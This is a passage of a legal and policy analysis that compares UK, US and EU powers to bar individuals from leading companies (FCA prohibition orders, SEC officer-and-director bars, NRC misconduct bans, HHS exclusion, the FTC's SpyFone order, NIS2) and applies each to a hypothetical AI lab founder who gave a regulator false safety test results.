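A lab leader accused of approving a false safety report would probably use the same defences as Staley, and might have more success. Staley knew more about his friendship with Epstein than anyone else at Barclays. The head of a lab often knows less about a test than the people who ran it, and could plausibly say that the report matched what those people had said. The example lab's founder could not plausibly say this, because the regulator has found that they knew the results were false.

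The FCA also made its own case harder by keeping poor records of its calls with Higgins. Davidson could not say whether he had asked for the wording about a close relationship, and the judges spent many pages working out what the FCA had wanted to know. An AI regulator could avoid this by putting precise questions in writing.

The FCA had decided to fine Staley £1,812,800. The Tribunal reduced the fine to £1,107,306.92 because Barclays had cancelled deferred shares that the FCA had counted as part of his income. The final figure includes a 10% increase because the FCA and the PRA had fined him £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter.

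The Tribunal found no reason to interfere with the ban. It accepted that Staley had done well as chief executive and that there was no evidence he had lacked integrity at any other time in a long career. But it gave more weight to his seniority, the recent fine, his lack of remorse and the possible damage to confidence in the financial system. The FCA did not have to show that any customer had lost money.

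Staley did not seek permission to appeal in time, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) put the ban into effect on 23 July. This was the FCA's first attempt to ban a current or former chief executive of one of Britain's four biggest banks, according to 4 Stone Buildings' *Staley v FCA* (2025). The case is strong evidence that a regulator can ban a powerful executive for misleading it, but weaker evidence about founders, because Staley was an employee the board could replace.

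### Approval before appointment

In UK finance, bans supplement a system of prior approval. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016, a firm must get the regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role. The regulator can grant approval only if it is satisfied that the candidate is fit and proper. The firm and the candidate therefore have to make the case for approval, whereas the FCA has to justify a ban.

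Each senior manager also has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can look up who was in charge of the relevant area and ask whether that person took reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Staff below this level who could seriously harm the firm or its customers do not need the regulator's approval, but their employer must certify every year that they are fit and proper.

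Prior approval may be one reason bans are rare. Some unsuitable candidates presumably never apply, and others leave when an investigation begins, as Staley did. The FCA made 21 prohibitions in 2025/26, including partial ones, compared with 30 the year before. Twelve of the 21 came from enforcement investigations and nine from the team that checks whether firms and individuals still meet minimum standards. The Insolvency Service recorded 1,153 director disqualifications in the same year, although the two systems cover very different numbers of people. The FCA's figures do not separate chief executives from junior advisers, so they do not show how often it bans people at the top.

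The government now wants less prior approval. In July 2025 the Treasury, the FCA and the PRA began consulting on reforms to the regime, with the shared aim of halving the burden on firms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government's response, said that several of the legal requirements had not further improved firms' governance or conduct, and reported that some respondents thought the annual certificate had become a formality. Many of the 58 respondents were firms that pay for the system, so their view of its benefits warrants some caution. A small minority argued that certification strengthens accountability among staff below senior management.

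The regulators have already made the changes that do not require a new Act. Most took effect on 24 April 2026 and the rest in July and September, according to CMS's *First phase of Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) reforms go ahead* (2026). The changes concern practical matters such as criminal record checks, references and statements of responsibilities.

The larger changes would remove certification from the 2000 Act and let firms fill some senior roles by assessing candidates themselves and then notifying the regulator. The FCA and the PRA opened consultations on their part of these changes on 22 October. They propose to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, and the FCA estimates that the whole package would save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Law360's *FCA Senior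 Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that lawyers have warned that replacing approval with notification could let in "bad apples".

Parliament still has to change the law. Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026) links the reforms to a bill in the King's Speech of May 2026, presumably the Financial Services and Markets Bill. By late November that bill had passed the House of Lords and was in the Commons, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026).

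The Treasury's list of changes does not include section 56, and a firm could still check the register for banned people before appointing anyone. For the roles affected, though, the FCA could no longer reject someone it has doubts about but has never banned.

### Applying section 56 to the example lab

The founder of the example lab would almost certainly fail the fit and proper test. The founder knowingly gave a regulator false results about the lab's own product, whereas Staley approved a misleading letter, written by someone else, about his own private life. Section 56 applies to any individual, including people who have never worked in finance, so the FCA might be able to make an order. After Frensham, it would have to explain why lying to a safety regulator made the founder a risk in finance. That seems possible, because the FCA also depends on honest answers.

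But the order would not affect the founder's work at the lab, because training AI models is not a regulated financial activity. A lab also does not need authorisation merely because banks use its models. The Treasury can designate important suppliers to the financial sector as "critical third parties", which gives the regulators some power over those suppliers' services, but designation does not make a supplier an authorised firm. If the lab owned an authorised business, such as an investment adviser, the founder would have to give up any role in that business's regulated work but could keep running everything else.

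Copying financial regulation for AI, as several proposals would, therefore requires first defining the regulated activity. Labs would need to know before starting a training run whether they needed permission. If the definition were too narrow, a barred leader could do similar work just outside it, much as some financial advisers move to less regulated markets. A very broad definition would require university researchers to apply for licences.

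The regulator would also need a register of firms with permission to carry on the activity. The duty to take reasonable care when hiring is effective in finance because the FCA knows which firms it applies to and can withdraw their authorisation. Without a register, a barred founder could join a new lab unknown to the regulator, and nobody there would have a duty to check.

Then there would have to be a list of roles that need approval, probably including the chief executive, the head of research and whoever signs off safety tests. Each person in these roles would have a written list of responsibilities. The example lab's founder personally gave the regulator the false results, but in most cases a report would pass through several people, and the regulator would need to know which of them was responsible for its accuracy.

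Cost is a weaker objection for frontier AI labs than in finance, where certification alone covers about 139,000 people. If each of the five main lab groups had ten approved roles, the regulator would have only 50 people to examine. It could examine each of them closely, though it would need staff who understood the work well enough to judge competence.

Even a complete system of this kind would let the founder keep their shares, because a prohibition order can only forbid functions, and owning shares is not one. Financial regulators deal with owners separately, by vetting anyone who wants to acquire a large stake in an authorised firm. They can still have difficulty with a founder who already has control, as the FCA did with the hedge fund manager Crispin Odey.

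## SEC officer-and-director bars

Four of the five main lab groups now trade on the US stock market, so their leaders answer to the SEC for what they tell investors. If a leader defrauds investors, the SEC can seek an officer-and-director bar. Unlike an FCA prohibition order, this bar could remove a lab's founder as chief executive. But Congress created the power to protect investors, so a danger to anyone else can justify a bar only if someone deceived investors about it.

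### Which violations can lead to a bar

Two provisions let federal courts impose officer-and-director bars, and two let the SEC impose them itself. Section 20(e) of the Securities Act of 1933 lets a court bar someone who violated section 17(a)(1) of that Act, which prohibits fraud in offering or selling securities. Section 21(d)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets a court bar someone who violated section 10(b), a broader prohibition on fraud in connection with buying or selling securities, or the rules made under it. In both cases, the court must also find that the person's conduct shows they are unfit to be an officer or director.

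In 2002 Congress gave the SEC equivalent powers in its own administrative proceedings. Section 8A(f) of the 1933 Act (OpenJurist, *15 USC 77h1*) applies to violations of section 17(a)(1), and section 21C(f) of the 1934 Act applies to violations of section 10(b).

All four powers therefore require fraud, which here means that the person intended to deceive or was at least reckless about the truth. A careless mistake in a safety report would not be enough, even if the lab repeated it to investors. The recklessness must also concern what investors were told. A founder who warns investors that the next model may be dangerous, and then trains it anyway, may be taking a grave risk without committing securities fraud.

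The fraud can happen at a private company, because private companies sell shares too. *SEC v. Rogas* (2026), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, involved a co-founder of NS8, a private fraud-detection software company, who had falsified the company's bank statements to deceive investors. The SEC has also charged the founder of Nate, an AI company, with raising more than $42 million through false statements about its use of AI, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

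### The test of unfitness

Congress originally let courts bar people only for "substantial unfitness". A Senate committee thought this standard "inordinately high" because judges were declining to bar people even after egregious misconduct. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 removed the word "substantial".

Courts still assess unfitness using six factors from SEC v. Patel, a 1995 case whose facts partly resemble those of the example lab. Patel had co-founded Par Pharmaceutical, a generic drug maker that gave false information to the US drug regulator. The SEC sued him over shares he sold before other investors learned of the deception.

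In *SEC v. Bankosky* (2013), the Second Circuit explained how the Patel factors work under the lower standard. Brent Bankosky, a manager at the drug company Takeda, used inside information about planned deals to make $63,000. The trial judge barred him for ten years, although he was neither an officer nor a board member. On appeal, the SEC supported the bar but argued that the Patel factors no longer applied after 2002. The court rejected that argument, reasoning that anyone who is substantially unfit must also be unfit, so the factors still help identify evidence of unfitness.

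The *Patel* court also held that a trial judge can ignore some of the six factors and add others, but must give some factual support for each factor relied on. The six came from an article by the law professor Jayne Barnard. Her later *Rule 10b-5 and the "Unfitness" Question* proposed nine, including investors' losses, the use of concealment and whether the person's contrition is credible. A few courts have used the longer list alongside *Patel*'s.

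The Patel factors apply to the example lab's founder only if there was a securities violation. Suppose the founder showed investors the same false safety results during a funding round. The table compares this version of the founder with Rogas, whom a court barred for life.

| Patel factor | Adam Rogas | The example lab's founder |
|---|---|---|
| How egregious the securities violation was | Falsified bank statements every month for 30 months, while NS8 raised about $149 million | Gave investors one set of false results, perhaps while raising far more money |
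| Whether the person is a repeat offender | No earlier prosecution for a securities violation | No known earlier violation |
| The person's role at the time | President and chief executive | Chief executive |
| State of mind | Admitted that he acted knowingly and intended to defraud | Knew the results were false when giving them to investors |
| Economic stake in the violation | Received more than $17.5 million by selling shares back to NS8 | Owns 11% of the lab, but may not have sold any shares |
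| Likelihood of further misconduct | Continued after the SEC sent subpoenas, and later breached an order freezing his assets | Hard to judge from one incident, though the founder still controls what the lab reports |

The founder's role and state of mind weigh heavily in favour of a bar. The founder's financial stake probably does too, since a failed safety test could have reduced the value of the shares even if the founder never sold any. The clean record weighs against a bar, but the Second Circuit held in Rogas's case that a court can impose even a lifetime bar without an earlier offence.

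The egregiousness factor fits AI badly because it measures how serious the violation of securities law was. A lie that put the public in great danger but barely affected the share price could look less serious than one that caused investors large losses. A judge could consider the public danger separately, since the list of factors is not exclusive, but would be going beyond the usual reasons for a bar.

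The two sides would probably argue mostly about whether the founder was likely to commit further misconduct, which the appeals court called the overarching concern. The founder's lawyers would present the false results as a single lapse under pressure. The SEC would look for other tests the founder had misreported, and for signs that the founder had punished staff who objected. The judges counted it against Rogas that he had an employee fired after learning that the employee had reported the fraud.

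### Length, settlements and the Jarkesy ruling

A court can bar someone permanently or for any fixed period, and can attach conditions. Casebriefs' *SEC v. Patel*, a summary for law students, explains that a court should consider a conditional or time-limited bar before imposing one for life, especially on someone with no previous wrongdoing. The Patel judges suggested, for example, limiting a bar to one industry. A court could therefore bar a founder from leading public AI companies but let them run a public retailer. It could not extend the bar to private AI companies.

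Rogas argued that his bar should last at most five years because his conduct was "entirely aberrational". The trial judge rejected this because Rogas had altered the statements every month and used them in three separate share offerings. The appeals court found no error.

Many people accept a bar in a settlement. In the year to September 2024, 33 individuals settled accounting and auditing cases with the SEC, and about 58% of them agreed not to serve as officers or directors, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity FY 2024* (2025). Others settle most of the case and leave the bar to a judge. Rogas agreed that the court would bar him but kept the right to contest the bar's length, though for that purpose he had to accept the SEC's allegations as true.

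This arrangement can favour the defendant. In 2012 a New York judge refused to bar Yeroush, a defendant in the iShopNoMarkup.com case, even though his settlement prevented him from denying the violation.

Settlements are also hard to reopen. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi upheld the SEC's refusal to modify one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026). A lab leader who accepted a ten-year bar to avoid a trial could not count on getting it shortened later.

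The SEC now has less use for its administrative powers because of SEC v. Jarkesy, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2024. The SEC had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Court held 6–3 that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud.

The ruling concerned penalties, and the justices did not decide whether the SEC can still impose an officer-and-director bar in a contested administrative case. A bar is easier to defend than a fine because it is mainly meant to protect investors, and American law has traditionally let judges issue protective orders without a jury. But the SEC usually wants a penalty as well as a bar, so it has good reason to take the whole case to court. There a jury can decide whether the defendant committed fraud, and the judge then decides on the bar. If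 the defendant agrees to settle, the SEC can still issue the bar itself.

Obtaining a bar in court can take years. The SEC sued Rogas in September 2020, and the trial judge imposed the bar in December 2024. The case took this long partly because the court paused it while prosecutors pursued a criminal one. Rogas had resigned before the judge imposed the bar, but a lab founder with a majority of the votes might not resign.

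### How many people the SEC bars

The SEC obtained 133 officer-and-director bars in the fiscal year ending 30 September 2023, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2024 Year-End Update*. The number fell to 124 in fiscal 2024, which the SEC described as the second-highest in a decade, and to 119 in fiscal 2025, according to the release reproduced by CLS Blue Sky Blog.

The number of officer-and-director bars in fiscal 2026 is less certain. The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions of all kinds, down from 456 a year earlier. The 348 include 113 "follow-on" proceedings, which seek to bar people from certain work in the securities markets rather than from serving as officers or directors of public companies. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) compares the main figures for the last three fiscal years but omits officer-and-director bars.

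If bars had fallen in proportion to all enforcement actions, there would have been about 91 in 2026. The true number may well be higher, because actions fell 22% between 2024 and 2025 while bars fell only 4%.

The SEC's current leaders say that they want to hold individuals accountable, and about two-thirds of the SEC's standalone cases in both 2025 and 2026 charged at least one person. But its actions against listed companies fell 71% in fiscal 2026, according to *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall 2026). WilmerHale expects the enforcement division to become more assertive, with fraud and false financial reporting among its priorities. A lie about safety that inflated a lab's share price would, in principle, fit those priorities.

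### What a listing changes

A false safety report counts as securities fraud only if it deceived investors about something important to them. This condition could be easy to meet at a lab that sells shares on the promise of a powerful new model. If the regulator might block that model, investors would want to know about a failed test.

Drug companies face a similar problem because their value can depend on what a regulator thinks of one product. In fiscal 2025 the SEC charged Allarity Therapeutics with concealing from investors the US drug regulator's harsh criticism of its main cancer drug, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. The SEC could bring a similar charge against a lab that hid from investors an AI regulator's criticism of its main model.

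Silence is harder to punish than a misleading statement. In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), a private lawsuit, the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not break the rule against misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A lab that never mentioned a safety test to investors would be in a stronger position than one that announced its model had passed. Complete silence becomes much harder to maintain once the lab lists its shares, because it then has to discuss significant risks in regular reports that its chief executive has to certify.

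The bar also applies only to posts at companies that report to the SEC. A company must generally report if it lists its shares on a US exchange or sells shares to the public in a registered offering. A private company must also report if it has more than $10 million in assets and at least 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. But shares that employees received as pay generally do not count, so a lab can have thousands of staff shareholders without having to report.

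Officer-and-director bars began to cover Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, when its registration took effect shortly before trading began in November. The registration statement it filed in October named the people who would be its officers and directors, but filing it did not by itself bring the company within a bar. A person subject to a bar could lawfully have been Anthropic's chief executive, president or chair in September 2026, but not in December. The same person could still hold any of these posts at OpenAI, which has not yet listed.

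The limit also makes bars harder to apply to labs inside larger groups. SEC rules define an officer as a president, vice president, finance chief or similar official, or anyone who routinely does equivalent work. The head of an AI subsidiary might fall outside a bar if they made no policy for the listed parent. A court would have to examine how the group worked in practice. A chief scientist who led research without setting company policy might not be an officer either.

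### Elizabeth Holmes and Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a private company that claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. In March 2018 the SEC charged her, the company and its former president, Ramesh Balwani, with raising more than $700 million through false statements about the technology and the business.

The SEC alleged that Theranos's own analyser could perform only a small number of tests, and that the company ran most patients' tests on other manufacturers' machines. Holmes had also claimed that the US military was using the technology in Afghanistan and that the company would earn more than $100 million in revenue in 2014. According to the SEC, the military had never deployed it, and revenue that year was little more than $100,000.

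Holmes's conduct resembles a false safety report at an AI lab, since she misrepresented what a technical product could do and outsiders could not easily check her claims. The product also endangered patients, who might act on a wrong result. But the SEC's case rested on what she had told investors, and the agency would have had no grounds for a bar if she had misled only patients.

Holmes settled on the day the SEC announced the charges, without admitting or denying them. She agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty, to return 18.9 million shares and not to serve as an officer or director of a public company for ten years. She also gave up her voting control by converting her super-voting shares into ordinary ones.

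The bar had no immediate effect on Elizabeth Holmes's job because Theranos was private. She remained chief executive for another three months, until 15 June 2018, the day federal prosecutors announced criminal charges against her and Balwani. She stayed on as chair of the board. Theranos announced in September that it would dissolve. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors, and a judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

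Giving up her votes may have mattered more than the bar, since other shareholders could now replace her. The text of the four bar powers does not mention shares, and the SEC obtained this term by agreement. Courts have occasionally gone beyond a bar without the defendant's consent. In 1993 a New York judge barred the financier Victor Posner and his son from serving as officers or directors of public companies, and also ordered them to put their shares in the public companies they controlled into a voting trust. The example lab's founder would have strong reason to resist such a term, because 55% of the votes are more useful than the title of chief executive to someone who wants to direct a lab.

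### Elon Musk and Tesla

On 7 August 2018 Elon Musk, then chairman and chief executive of Tesla, wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking the company private at $420 a share, adding "Funding secured". Tesla's share price jumped. The SEC sued him on 27 September, alleging that he had not discussed the main terms of such a deal with any potential investor.

The SEC asked the court to bar Musk from serving as an officer or director of any public company, which would have removed him from Tesla's management. Tesla's shares fell by about 14% the next day. On 29 September the two sides announced a settlement in which Musk remained chief executive and a board member but gave up the chairmanship for at least three years. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, and Tesla had to appoint two new independent directors and supervise his public statements about the company. Musk neither admitted nor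 denied the allegations. The shares rose by about 17% on the next trading day.

The market's reaction shows why the SEC might hesitate to remove a founder. The agency exists to protect investors, and Tesla's investors thought they would lose money if Musk left. Jay Clayton, the SEC's chairman at the time, acknowledged that a company's success may depend on particular individuals. An AI safety regulator would have less reason to consider the share price, but the SEC would face the same conflict at a lab whose investors thought its success depended on its founder.

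The evidence may have mattered too. In 2023 a jury in San Francisco found Musk not liable to investors who had sued over the same tweets. That case raised different legal questions, but it suggests that a trial would have carried some risk for the SEC.

Losing the chairmanship did little to reduce Musk's influence. Robyn Denholm, already a Tesla director, took over as chair in November 2018, while Musk continued to run the company. In 2019 the SEC asked the court to hold him in contempt over a tweet about car production, and they settled by agreeing on a more detailed list of subjects he needed a lawyer's approval to write about. He later tried to end that part of the settlement, but the courts refused.

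Even the full bar that the SEC first sought against Musk would not have removed him from SpaceX, which was private in 2018, or stopped him from founding xAI as a private company in 2023. A permanent bar would have affected SpaceX only when it went public in June 2026. Musk would have had to give up his posts there or keep the company private.

### The example lab and the three powers compared

The SEC could not seek a bar against the example lab's founder on the facts established so far, because lying to a safety regulator is not in itself securities fraud. It would need evidence that the founder also deceived investors, for instance by telling them that the model had passed the regulator's tests. Such evidence is more likely because the lab is preparing to list its shares. Before the listing, the founder would probably have to sign a registration statement and answer detailed questions from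 the banks selling the shares.

If the SEC proved fraud, the founder would probably receive a bar of several years, or perhaps a permanent one if investigators found a pattern of deception. The founder could still lead the lab while it remained private. To go public, the lab would need a new chief executive, and the founder would have to leave the board. Keeping the founder would therefore mean doing without money from public investors. But private investors have supplied frontier labs with tens of billions of dollars, so a successful lab might decide to delay listing.

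If the lab had already gone public, the founder would have to give up both posts immediately. But the founder's votes would still elect the directors who chose the next chief executive, and a standard bar would not stop the founder from working at the lab as a researcher. Breaching a court-ordered bar is contempt of court, punishable by fines or prison, but the SEC would have to show that the founder was doing an officer's job under a researcher's title.

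Of the three powers, the SEC bar is the most direct threat to the chief executive of a listed American lab.

| | UK disqualification order | FCA prohibition order | SEC officer-and-director bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A ground in the 1986 Act, such as a conviction, an insolvency or a public interest application | The FCA's judgement that a person is unsuitable for regulated financial work | Securities fraud under section 17(a)(1) or section 10(b) |
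| Decision-maker | A court, or the Secretary of State if the person signs an undertaking | The FCA, subject to a challenge in the Upper Tribunal | A federal court, or the SEC in administrative proceedings |
| Standard | Unfitness on most of the main grounds; a conviction can be enough under sections 2 and 5A | Not fit and proper, judged by honesty, competence and financial soundness | Unfitness, usually assessed with the Patel factors |
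| Scope | Being a director, or helping to promote, form or manage a company in any industry | Some or all functions connected with regulated financial activities | Being an officer or director of a company that reports to the SEC |
| Length | Up to 15 years | Indefinite, until the FCA varies or revokes it | Any fixed period, or permanent |
| Breach | Up to two years in prison, a fine, and possible liability for company debts | A fine, unlimited in England and Wales | Contempt of a court order, with fines or prison; civil penalties for breaching an SEC order |
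| Result for the example lab | The founder could lose any role in managing the UK subsidiary but would keep control of the Delaware parent | No effect on the founder's AI work | No bar unless the founder defrauded investors; if so, the founder could lead the lab only while it stayed private, and would keep the shares |

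## Bars from a single industry or activity outside finance

An FCA prohibition order can cover a person's work regardless of their job title, but only in finance. US authorities use similar bars in nuclear power, health care and consumer software. These bars are the closest existing models for an order barring someone from leading AI development. They differ greatly in how precisely they define the forbidden work.

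### The nuclear deliberate misconduct rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and many uses of radioactive material. It can bar individuals under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, usually for breaking its deliberate misconduct rule. The version for reactors, eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct* (1998), prohibits deliberate misconduct that makes a licence holder break a rule or licence condition, or would have done so if nobody had noticed. It also prohibits giving the NRC information that the person knows is incomplete or inaccurate in a way material to the NRC.

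The NRC's rule applies to licence holders' employees, contractors, suppliers and consultants. According to a notice on govinfo, the NRC wanted people with and without licences to know they could personally face enforcement. A similar rule for AI could cover an outside company that tested a lab's models and knowingly passed on false results.

The NRC's *In the Matter of David Huey; Order* (2025) is a good example of how these bars are worded. Huey was a manager at Titan Inspection, which uses radioactive sources to inspect industrial equipment. In November 2022 he told an employee to work at a site in West Virginia without the second qualified person that NRC rules require. The NRC barred him for three years from "conducting, supervising, directing, or in any other way engaging in NRC-licensed activities".

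This wording would cover a founder who gives up every title but still tells researchers what to train, because that is directing the work. The NRC also does not have to show that the person is a manager, which would be difficult with a UK disqualification order against a "scientific adviser".

The order defines the forbidden work as anything done under an NRC licence. Even this definition has a gap, because most US states license many radioactive materials themselves. The order covers a state licence holder only when it works in places that the NRC regulates. Titan had a Pennsylvania licence, and the order's wording did not stop Huey from working under it in Pennsylvania.

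Huey also had to stop any current NRC-licensed work and give his employer a copy of the order. For a year after the ban ends, he must tell the NRC within 20 days of accepting licensed work and explain why the agency should trust him. The NRC lists each ban on its website for as long as the ban lasts.

An NRC ban can be permanent or last for a fixed period, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). The NRC more often uses milder measures. In 2025, 56 of its 71 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions were notices of violation without a fine.

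The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals* includes one case much like the example lab's. In 2010 Jaime Sánchez, the president of S&R Engineering, told the NRC that his company had transferred a portable nuclear gauge to another licence holder when the company still had it. The NRC barred him for five years. If lying about one gauge can lead to a five-year ban, an AI regulator with the same rule could easily justify a ban at least as long for the founder who gave it false safety results.

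### The Davis-Besse case

The NRC's best-known bans followed a near-disaster at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors whether they had found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor lid. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, replied that it had seen no sign of leaking nozzles. Partly because of FirstEnergy's answers, the NRC let the plant run until February 2002 instead of shutting it down for inspection by the end of December.

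In March 2002 FirstEnergy found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold in the reactor's pressurised coolant. Acid deposits had hidden many of the nozzles during earlier inspections, but the company's first written reply had not disclosed this.

David Geisen, the plant's manager of design engineering, had approved three written replies and was the manager responsible for their accuracy. The NRC (2006) barred him from licensed work for five years, effective immediately. It also banned four others who, like Geisen, did not run the company: a compliance supervisor, a technical services director and a system engineer for five years each, and a senior design engineer for one year.

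Geisen accepted that some of his statements had been false but denied knowing this at the time. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011) describes how the case ended. In 2009 a majority of a panel of the agency's own judges set the ban aside because NRC staff had not shown that he probably knew the statements were false. The Commission upheld that decision in 2010 but acknowledged that the panel could reasonably have decided the other way.

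A criminal jury had already convicted Geisen of concealing a material fact and making false statements to the NRC, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. Oddly, prosecutors met the stricter criminal standard of proof while the regulator failed to meet the civil one. The evidence was largely circumstantial, and the two sets of decision-makers reached different views of what he knew.

Direct evidence of intent seems to have been more common in other cases. In a filing published by the NRC, Geisen's lawyers reviewed 47 other five-year bans and found that the NRC's summaries described direct evidence of intentional misconduct in 44. His lawyers had an interest in making his case look unusual, but their count is consistent with the rule, which requires proof of knowledge. That requirement probably makes it harder to bar senior executives, who can more easily say that they relied on their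 staff.

The NRC can ban someone immediately if it has "adequate evidence", a standard similar to the probable cause that American police need for an arrest. Geisen's ban took effect immediately, so it had been in force for more than three years when the panel set it aside. The NRC had issued the order almost four years after the damage was discovered, which one of the judges thought was ample time to hear him first.

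An AI regulator would want the same power to act immediately, but it would need to offer a quick hearing afterwards. Otherwise, a person could serve most of a ban before getting it overturned. If the example lab's founder denied knowing that the results were false, the case could depend on the same kind of emails and approvals as Geisen's did.

### Exclusion from US health programmes

The US Department of Health and Human Services can exclude people from federal health programmes under section 1128 of the Social Security Act. These programmes include Medicare, which mainly covers older people, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Exclusion stops the programmes from paying for anything the excluded person supplies. It does not make it illegal to practise medicine or run a hospital, but few American hospitals can employ an excluded person because most depend on money from these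 programmes.

*The Effect of Exclusion From Participation in Federal Health Care Programs* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2013) sets out the consequences of exclusion. An excluded person cannot be chief executive, finance chief or general counsel of a provider whose services the programmes pay for. They also cannot help with strategic planning, computer systems or staff training unless that work is wholly unrelated to the programmes. These restrictions apply even if the person works unpaid.

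In 2013, a provider that employed someone it knew or should have known was on the exclusion list also risked a penalty of up to $10,000 for each item or service that person supplied, plus up to three times the amount claimed. Employers therefore have a strong reason to check the list, although no federal law requires them to.

Exclusion is compulsory after certain convictions, normally for at least five years. The HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *Final Decision on Review of Administrative Law Judge Decision* (2012) concerned the five-year exclusion of Scott Harkonen, a former drug company chief executive. A jury had convicted him of wire fraud over a press release containing false statements about a clinical study, according to *Harkonen v. Sebelius et al*. A press release that misreported an AI model's safety tests would be a close equivalent, but a conviction over it would lead to exclusion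 only if the case had the necessary link to health care.

For some lesser offences, the department can choose whether to exclude someone, and the usual period is three years. It used this power against Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell, three senior executives of Purdue Frederick, which marketed the painkiller OxyContin. The D.C. Circuit's *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012) describes how unnamed employees, intending to defraud or mislead, promoted the drug as less addictive than other painkillers. The company pleaded guilty to a felony and paid about $600 million.

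The executives pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour under the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the executives had taken part in the fraud or known about it. They admitted only that they had the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the false claims. The department first decided to exclude them for 20 years, then reduced this to 15 and finally to 12.

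On appeal, they argued that an offence that required no proof of intent could not be one "relating to fraud", as the Act required. The court disagreed because the facts behind their convictions plainly involved fraud. It did not consider exclusion a criminal punishment, and thought the government could refuse to deal with senior officers who had failed to prevent a fraud against it.

But the court sent the case back because the department had not explained why these executives should be excluded for 12 years, four times the usual three. Every earlier case that the department cited for a long exclusion started from the mandatory five-year minimum and involved a felony or a prison sentence for Medicare fraud.

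In the Davis-Besse case, the NRC failed to keep a ban on a manager because it could not prove what he knew. The health department, by contrast, could exclude the top executives because it only had to show their authority and a conviction connected to the fraud. A safety law that punished lab leaders for failing to prevent false reports would therefore cover far more chief executives than one that required proof that they lied.

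Such a law could also unfairly end the career of a leader who had set up sensible checks that a few employees evaded, and capable people might refuse to take responsibility for safety. One of the judges, Stephen Williams, complained that the court's reading set no clear limit on how loosely an offence could relate to fraud. A legislature could reduce these problems by allowing a defence for leaders who had taken reasonable precautions and reserving the longest bars for those who knew of the wrongdoing.

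Governments could also copy the funding rule and refuse to buy from any lab that a barred person helped manage. This would work quickly against a lab with large defence contracts, but poorly against one that sold mainly to businesses and the public.

### SpyFone and surveillance software

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has barred Scott Zuckerman, the chief executive of Support King, from a type of software. The company's SpyFone app let customers monitor other people's phones. The FTC alleged that the company secretly collected and shared data on people's movements, phone use and online activities (*In the Matter of Support King, LLC*).

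The legal basis was section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Zuckerman and the company settled, and the FTC issued its final order in December 2021. According to the FTC, the order bans them from "offering, promoting, selling, or advertising any surveillance app, service, or business". FTC orders of this kind normally last 20 years.

The order also requires Zuckerman's other businesses to run information security programmes and have an outside assessor check them every two years. A regulator could set similar terms for an AI leader whose fault was carelessness, letting them continue to work under inspection.

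In June 2025 Zuckerman asked the FTC to cancel the order or exempt his new business. He said Support King had closed and that the cost of compliance was stopping him from expanding his other companies. Privacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), opposed the request. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that the order burdened him but argued "that is the point", according to Inside Telecom's *SpyFone Founder Fights FTC Ban as Privacy Concerns Return*.

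He may also have returned to the business. TechCrunch linked him to another phone-monitoring app, SpyTrac, which went offline after TechCrunch's journalists spoke to him, according to Inside Telecom. That link comes from a press report, not a legal finding. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Rejects Spyware Company Owner’s Attempt to Overturn Ban* (2025) reports that the FTC cited his non-compliance when it rejected the petition in December 2025, and that the agency's own complaints included alleged failures to protect sensitive personal information in 2023.

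The FTC could not use section 5 against the example lab's founder merely for lying to a safety regulator. It would have a better case if the lab had also advertised the false results to customers. Even then, the SpyFone order is limited as a precedent, because Zuckerman agreed to it and his company was small. If a founder contested a ban from all AI work, the FTC would have to show that such a broad order was reasonably related to the deception.

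### Powers aimed at technology managers

The European Union's NIS2 Directive sets cybersecurity duties for "essential entities", such as large energy, transport, health and cloud computing companies. If a company fails to fix a breach of these duties by a deadline, Article 32(5)(b) requires member states to let the authorities seek a temporary ban on anyone with managerial responsibilities at chief executive or legal representative level. The ban covers only managerial functions in that company and must end once the company does what the authorities asked.

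This ban is meant to make a company comply, and it gives little protection against a dangerous individual. The chief executive could end the ban by having the company fix the problem, or could run another company in the meantime. A lab that sold access to its models over the internet might qualify as a cloud provider, but a false report about a model's general safety would not be grounds for a ban unless it also involved a breach of the cybersecurity rules.

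Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. There is no widely reported case of authorities using Article 32(5)(b) against a senior technology leader.

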